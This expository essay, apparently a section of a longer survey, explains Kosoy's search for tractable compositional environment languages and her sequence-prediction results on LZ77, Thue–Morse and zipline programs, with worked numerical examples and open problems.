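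A short description doesn't make an environment tractable. The row of a hundred lights that counts in binary can be described briefly, but turning on all the lights takes $2^{100}-1$ actions. The language also has to restrict how the parts affect one another, without excluding too much of the real world.

Of Kosoy's candidates, the language of compositional polytope MDPs has the strongest claim about planning. Its basic pieces are small MDPs without traps, where the long-run average reward depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. These frequencies can't be negative, they add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so the possible lists of frequencies form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Linear programming finds the list with the highest average reward in polynomial time.

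The first operation puts independent parts side by side. Twenty devices with ten states each have $10^{20}$ joint states, but the planner only has to solve twenty ten-state problems. This works because the devices don't affect one another and the total reward is a weighted sum of their rewards. A random rule determines which part moves next, so the language doesn't cover an agent that must decide how to divide its attention.

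The second operation combines processes on different timescales. Someone planning a trip to Paris has to think about hotels, the booking website and which key to press next, but doesn't yet have to think about the escalator at the airport. In Kosoy's language, the agent acts in a fast environment most of the time. Occasionally the slow environment changes, and the agent's recent habits in the fast environment determine how.

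For example, suppose a robot divides its time at a first site between working, which earns 1 point per step, and packing, which earns nothing. At each step of the slow timescale, it moves to a second site with probability equal to the share of its time it spends packing. Work at the second site earns 3 points per step, but at each slow step the robot has a 10% chance of having to return. A robot that only works at the first site averages 1 point per step. A robot that only packs at the first site spends 10/11 of its time at the second and averages 2.73 points per step.

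The planner can summarise the first site with the single rule that packing for a share $p$ of the time earns $1-p$ points per step. It can then solve the slow problem without returning to the fast one. Packing is valuable only because of where it leads, and Kosoy regards this operation as a natural way to formalise such instrumental values.

### What is known about these languages

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that the optimal policy for a polytope MDP can be computed in time polynomial in the length of the description. Kosoy's original account of the language makes the same claim "given some assumptions about the reward function" and outlines the construction without a full proof.

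One assumption is that the best reward from a fast environment is a linear function of what the slow environment needs from it. The robot's best reward, $1-p$, satisfies this. Suppose the robot can also work while packing, which earns 0.8 points and counts as packing half of the time. Its best rewards for packing shares of 0, ½ and 1 are then 1, 0.8 and 0. These don't lie on a straight line, so the assumption fails.

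The claim also concerns a limit where the parts take turns often and the slow environment is very slow compared with the fast one. The "length of the description" can be large, because the language requires listing every corner of each polytope of available actions. If the slow environment's input is thirty independent yes-or-no choices, there are about a billion corners. Regret bounds for learning such worlds were still an open problem in 2023.

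Less is known about Kosoy's other two candidates. String machines, which draw on category theory, use diagrams of boxes and wires to construct automata, including probabilistic ones, and can describe MDPs. One version can construct any Turing machine, which makes it as expressive as AIXI's programs and too powerful to be tractable. Kosoy sees natural ways to restrict it, but in 2023 nobody knew exactly what the restricted versions could express, and algorithms for planning and learning with them had yet to be developed. *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning* also uses category theory, in an independent framework that glues MDPs together.

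Infra-Bayesian logic combines logic with probability. In ordinary logic, a predicate such as "is red" corresponds to the set of things it is true of. In infra-Bayesian logic, it corresponds to an infradistribution, a generalisation of a set of probability distributions, so a formula can describe part of a world and leave the rest open. Kosoy has not been able to fully define the meaning of formulas in the version she prefers because of technical difficulties. A simpler version is fully defined but seems less natural for describing environments. She reports hints that the simplest, propositional version may be easier to compute with than ordinary logic, but this was unclear in 2023.

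### Agents that learn about computations

A different approach to limited computing power is a metacognitive agent, which can run programs and observe their output as well as act in the outside world. It has beliefs about what programs would output and improves them by experiment, as it does with its beliefs about the world.

This could let the agent use a hypothesis that it can't fully evaluate. For example, "the world is a random draw from Solomonoff's prior" is short to state, but no program can compute its consequences. If the world is computable, such a statement can be true, and the agent is uncertain only about the results of computations.

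Kosoy also hopes the approach will help with traps, because running a program usually does no lasting harm. An agent that survives long enough can therefore learn about computations by trial and error, then use that knowledge to plan more carefully in the outside world. Planning with traps would still be hard, because the theorem applies to every polynomial-time agent, however it plans. At best, the agent would do well when the relevant computations have a pattern it can learn.

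Scott Garrabrant's logical induction, an earlier method from MIRI, also learns to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. But its guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful convergence rates, and they cover the quality of its beliefs rather than how well an agent achieves its goals. It receives theorems in a fixed order, whereas a metacognitive agent should choose which programs to run.

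Kosoy suggests starting from a known result about learning an unknown automaton. The learner may run the automaton on any input, or propose a complete automaton and receive a counterexample if the proposal is wrong. With both kinds of query, it can find the right automaton, and the number of queries it needs is polynomial in the automaton's size. An agent can't ask for counterexamples directly, but it gets one whenever it predicts a program's output incorrectly. Kosoy has not yet turned this idea into a theorem about planning.

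### Predicting sequences

*Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) takes its name from stringology, the study of algorithms on strings of symbols. It starts with a task that involves no planning. At each step, the predictor guesses the next symbol, sees the right answer and updates its memory. The theorems bound the number of mistakes on every individual sequence, without using probability, in terms of the sequence's length $n$ and its complexity $m$ under a chosen measure.

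A predictor is statistically efficient for a measure if its number of mistakes is at most proportional to $m$, up to factors polynomial in $\log n$. It is computationally efficient if its memory is at most polynomial in $m$ and $\log n$, and its time per step is polynomial in the size of its memory. If the complexity grows very slowly, such a predictor can predict a long sequence without storing it.

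Kosoy notes that each of the well-known methods has a limitation. Solomonoff's predictor has a strong guarantee but is uncomputable. Deep learning predicts text extremely well, but we can prove strong bounds on its mistakes in only a few cases. Context-tree methods, like the one MC-AIXI-CTW uses, are fast and have guarantees for random processes, but the only deterministic sequences they cover are often those that repeat the same block forever.

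Her counting criterion determines which measures have a statistically efficient predictor. Let $\mathcal{N}_C(n,m)$ be the base-2 logarithm of the number of sequences of length $n$ with complexity at most $m$ under the measure $C$. A statistically efficient predictor exists if and only if

$$\mathcal{N}_C(n,m) \leq (m+1) \cdot \mathrm{poly}(\log m, \log n).$$

In one direction, the predictor lists all sequences that are simple enough and agree with the symbols so far, then predicts the next symbol by majority vote. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the list, so a predictor that starts with $2^{50}$ sequences makes at most 50 mistakes. In the other direction, a predictor that makes few mistakes on a sequence provides a short description of it, because the sequence can be reconstructed from the predictor and the positions and corrections of its mistakes. For a million-bit sequence with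 ten mistakes, listing them takes about 200 bits, so a given predictor can do this well on only a tiny fraction of million-bit sequences.

The criterion does not account for computing time, since the list may be exponentially long. Even Kolmogorov complexity satisfies it, because there are fewer than $2^{m+1}$ programs of at most $m$ bits. It is difficult to find a measure that also has a fast predictor.

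### Straight-line programs

A straight-line program builds a sequence by joining shorter pieces, which it can reuse any number of times. The Fibonacci word, for example, starts with the pieces 0 and 01. Each new piece is the previous piece followed by the one before it, which gives 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. Thirty rules, each joining two parts, produce 2,178,309 symbols. Kosoy measures a program's size by its total number of parts, which is 60 here. She chose this measure because hierarchical structure is common in many kinds of real data.

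LZ77, a compression method from 1977, makes it feasible to find patterns of this kind. It reads a sequence from left to right and cuts it into pieces. Each piece is either a new symbol or the longest stretch that also begins somewhere earlier. The size of the smallest straight-line program is at least the number of pieces, and at most a logarithmic factor larger.

Kosoy's Lempel–Ziv Plurality predictor looks for all earlier occurrences of the current factor. Each of them votes for the symbol that followed it, and the predictor chooses the symbol with the most votes. Occurrences that voted for the wrong symbol drop out, and when none are left, a new factor begins. Within a factor, each mistake eliminates at least half of the voters. There are fewer than $n$ voters at the start, and the place from which the factor is copied never drops out, so there are at most $\log_2 n$ mistakes after the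 factor's first symbol. Counting a possible mistake on the first symbol, a sequence with $m$ factors leads to at most

$$m\,(1 + \log_2 n)$$

mistakes, which is of order $m \log n$. The predictor stores only the factors, which takes on the order of $m \log n$ bits, and uses a compressed index published in 2023 to count the votes without unpacking the sequence. As far as Kosoy knows, nobody had used LZ77 for prediction before. Earlier predictors used a related method, LZ78, which can't compress a sequence of length $n$ to fewer than about $\sqrt{n}$ pieces.

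### The Thue–Morse sequence

The Thue–Morse sequence starts with 0 and repeatedly appends a copy of itself with every bit flipped. This gives 01, 0110, 01101001 and so on. The bit at position $i$, counting from 0, is 1 exactly when $i$ has an odd number of 1s in binary. Position 13 is 1101 in binary, which has three 1s, so its bit is 1.

An automaton with two states can calculate this by reading the binary digits of the position, changing state at every 1, and outputting its final state. Kosoy calls the number of states in the smallest such automaton the sequence's automaticity, so the base-2 automaticity of the Thue–Morse sequence is 2, however long the sequence gets. Automaticity depends strongly on the base, and most real data has no obvious base. Straight-line programs don't require a base, and their size is at most of order $k \log n$ times the automaticity in base $k$.

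For Thue–Morse, each doubling needs two rules, one for the sequence and one for its reverse. A program of size 78 is enough for the first $2^{20}$ bits, or about a million. LZ77 cuts the first 32 bits into ten factors:

$$0 \mid 1 \mid 1 \mid 01 \mid 0 \mid 0110 \mid 010 \mid 1101001 \mid 011001 \mid 101001$$

Suppose the predictor has seen 16 bits and its current factor is 110. This pattern occurred earlier at positions 1 and 7, where the next bits were 1 and 0, so the vote is tied. The correct bit is 1, which leaves only position 1. That position correctly predicts the next three bits and then fails, and a new factor begins.

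Each doubling adds two factors, so the first $2^{20}$ bits contain 40 factors. The predictor makes at most 40 × 21 = 840 mistakes, or 0.08% of its predictions. It needs to store about 1,600 bits, since each factor takes at most 20 bits for its length and 20 for the position it copies.

### Interleaved patterns

Straight-line programs work badly when two processes alternate. Suppose the even positions of a sequence repeat a block of 500 random bits and the odd positions repeat a block of 501. The pattern is simple, but the whole sequence repeats only after 501,000 symbols. Before that, a stretch of more than a few dozen symbols almost never repeats, because an earlier stretch would have to match it at both the even and the odd positions, so LZ77 needs thousands of factors.

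Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction II*, handles this case with a measure called arithmetic repetition complexity, the size of the smallest set of equations that determines the sequence. Each equation either specifies a single symbol or equates the symbols at one set of evenly spaced positions with those at a later set. The two-block example needs 1,001 equations for the first symbols and one for each block, 1,003 in total. The measure is never larger than the number of LZ77 factors. Kosoy proves that a polynomial-time predictor makes on the order of $m \log n$ mistakes for complexity $m$, but she has no useful bound on its memory.

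The second paper also covers automata that read the position from its last digit. Kosoy introduces zipline programs to remove the dependence on the base for these automata. Zipline programs interleave their pieces instead of joining them end to end. The Thue–Morse sequence can be built either way, since interleaving 0110 with its complement, 1001, gives 01101001, the same as joining them end to end. She has noted a possible connection to polytope MDPs, where interleaving would be similar to putting parts side by side and joining would be similar to combining timescales.

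A small zipline program can produce a sequence with a much higher arithmetic repetition complexity. Kosoy proved that the ratio is at most about $n^{1/3}$ for a sequence of $n$ symbols and asked whether this bound was the best possible. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) improves the exponent to 1/4, which lowers the bound for a million symbols from 254 to 63. Mayer also proves that the ratio grows almost as fast as $n^{1/4}$ for some long sequences, so the exponent can't be lowered further and the existing predictor's guarantee doesn't extend to all zipline programs. Whether another fast predictor could do better is still open. AI systems found the constructions and proofs, and a proof-checking program verified the technical details, except for some comparisons that rest on earlier results.

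The third paper, *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026), restricts zipline programs to obtain a bound on memory. In a layered program, all pieces at the same depth have the same number of strands, taken from a fixed list $R$. The complexity is the largest number of pieces at any depth. The new predictor's mistakes and memory are both nearly proportional to the complexity, but the memory bound grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a sequence of a million symbols, one factor in the memory bound is about 22 if $R$ contains only 2, and about 12,600 if it contains 2, 3 and 5. Kosoy leaves open whether a more expressive measure must always require more memory.

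The table gives the bounds for a fixed alphabet and, in the last row, a fixed list $R$. In each row, $m$ is the complexity under that row's measure.

| Measure | Mistakes, of order | Memory in bits, of order |
|---|---|---|
| Automaticity in base $k$, first digit first | $km \log m\,(\log n)^2$ | $km \log m \log n$ |
| Automaticity in base $k$, last digit first | $km \log(km) \log n$ | $m\,(k \log m \log n + (\log n)^2)$ |
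| LZ77 factors | $m \log n$ | $m \log n$ |
| Arithmetic repetition complexity | $m \log n$ | No useful bound |
| Layered zipline programs | $m \log m\,(\log n)^2$ | $m\,(\log n)^{\lvert R\rvert+1}$ |

*Efficient Lempel-Ziv Prediction with the Run-Length BWT* (2026), a follow-up by a researcher Kosoy mentored, uses a different compressed data structure for Lempel–Ziv prediction.

### How far this is from an agent

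These measures satisfy a version of Occam's razor and allow fast prediction, but they aren't yet a frugal universal prior. The predictors don't choose actions, and accurate predictions alone don't determine what an agent should do.

Learning theory also changes when the agent acts. Under the counting criterion, a class of $2^{40}$ possible passwords is small. A predictor that guesses the password one bit at a time makes at most 40 mistakes, because it sees the correct bit after each guess. An agent in the password game learns only that an attempt failed, so it needs about half a trillion attempts on average. A class that is small enough for easy prediction therefore doesn't guarantee low regret for an agent.

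Random errors in the data are a problem too. Flipping a random 1% of the first million bits of the Thue–Morse sequence creates about 10,000 new factors, roughly one per flip. The theorem's bound is then about 210,000 mistakes, while a predictor that always output the original sequence would make only 10,000. Kosoy calls the deterministic setting a toy model and expects that any decent predictor of text would have to handle randomness.

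The measures also count some sequences as complex even though a short program produces them. Writing the numbers from 1 to 65,535 in binary, one after another, gives 983,041 bits. This sequence contains all 32,768 patterns of 15 bits, and any sequence containing that many has at least 2,300 LZ77 factors. Morphic sequences, which are made by repeatedly replacing each symbol with a fixed string, typically have a straight-line complexity of order $\log n$, but according to Kosoy it grows as fast as $\sqrt{n}$ for some of them.

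Some failures of this kind are unavoidable. If a pseudorandom generator is secure, no efficient predictor does noticeably better than chance on its output, so every measure with an efficient predictor must rate that output as complex. This doesn't necessarily disqualify a measure, since people can't predict encrypted messages either and still act in a world that contains them. But a measure meant for the real world should rate the counting sequence as simple, because its pattern is obvious.

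A compositional language doesn't guarantee that learning is feasible either. Regular expressions, which programmers use to search text, build patterns from smaller ones by joining them, choosing between them and repeating them. Idan Attias, Lev Reyzin, Nathan Srebro and Gal Vardi showed in 2026 that even short regular expressions can be computationally hard to learn. One difficulty is that a short expression may correspond to an enormous deterministic automaton. "The twentieth bit from the end is 1" is easy to write as a regular expression, but a deterministic automaton that reads from left to right needs $2^{20}$ states, because its state must record the last twenty bits.

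This doesn't contradict Kosoy's theorems, because learning a regular expression usually means telling matching strings from non-matching ones, while her predictors receive a single sequence in order. But it shows that the choice of operations matters, and an agent that has to classify what it sees may face the harder problem.

Kosoy thinks the most serious criticism of her programme, and of similar research on the foundations of agency, is the gap between theory and practical algorithms. She says that until 2026 its models were either very simple, like small MDPs, or impossible to run, like AIXI and its time-limited versions. She replies that the search for compositional languages can close the gap, and that the prediction papers are the first major step. She says she has concrete ideas for extending them to random processes and to agents that earn rewards, and sees no obstacle in principle.

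The reply is fair for prediction, since these predictors run quickly on sequences that small MDPs can't describe compactly. But the two extensions include most of what makes an agent's problem hard. Kosoy also had not tried the Lempel–Ziv predictor on real text when a reader asked.

### Does deep learning already use such a prior?

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also raises the possibility that deep learning algorithms such as transformers may already be learning with a frugal universal prior. The prior would be implicit in which patterns the networks learn most readily, and a theory of deep learning could reveal it. Kosoy considers this plausible but doesn't prioritise developing such a theory, partly because many academics already work on the subject and partly because a breakthrough could make AI systems much more capable.

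Neural networks' success at predicting text is good evidence that they exploit some structure in the world. It is weaker evidence for the full conjecture, because a frugal universal prior must also make planning feasible, which next-word prediction doesn't test.

Some theory supports a link between deep networks and compositional structure. Tomaso Poggio and colleagues argued in 2017 that deep networks need far fewer units than shallow ones to approximate functions of many variables that are built by nesting simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. But a network that can represent a function can't necessarily learn it. For example, a small network can compute whether forty bits contain an odd number of 1s, because the calculation can be split into 39 steps with two inputs each. But finding those forty bits among many irrelevant ones, when some of the labels are wrong, is the problem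 of Learning Parities with Noise, which no known method solves efficiently.

Compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, is a more direct test. In 2024, Samuel Lippl and Kimberly Stachenfeld analysed simplified models that receive a separate, fixed feature for each part. Such a model can only add up values for the parts and combinations it saw in training. It can work out the price of a blue square from the prices of a red square, a red circle and a blue circle, if colour and shape each add a fixed amount. But if it learns that A matches B and that B matches C, it can't infer that A matches C. Real networks change their features during training, so they may escape this limit, but then the analysis no longer describes what they learn.

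Kosoy hopes that complexity measures like hers will describe how well deep networks generalise, and notes that experiments could test this. If networks made few mistakes on sequences with low arithmetic repetition complexity and many on equally long sequences with high complexity, that would support the idea. The counting sequence would be a useful check, because a network that learned to continue it from a short sample would be using a pattern that LZ77 misses.
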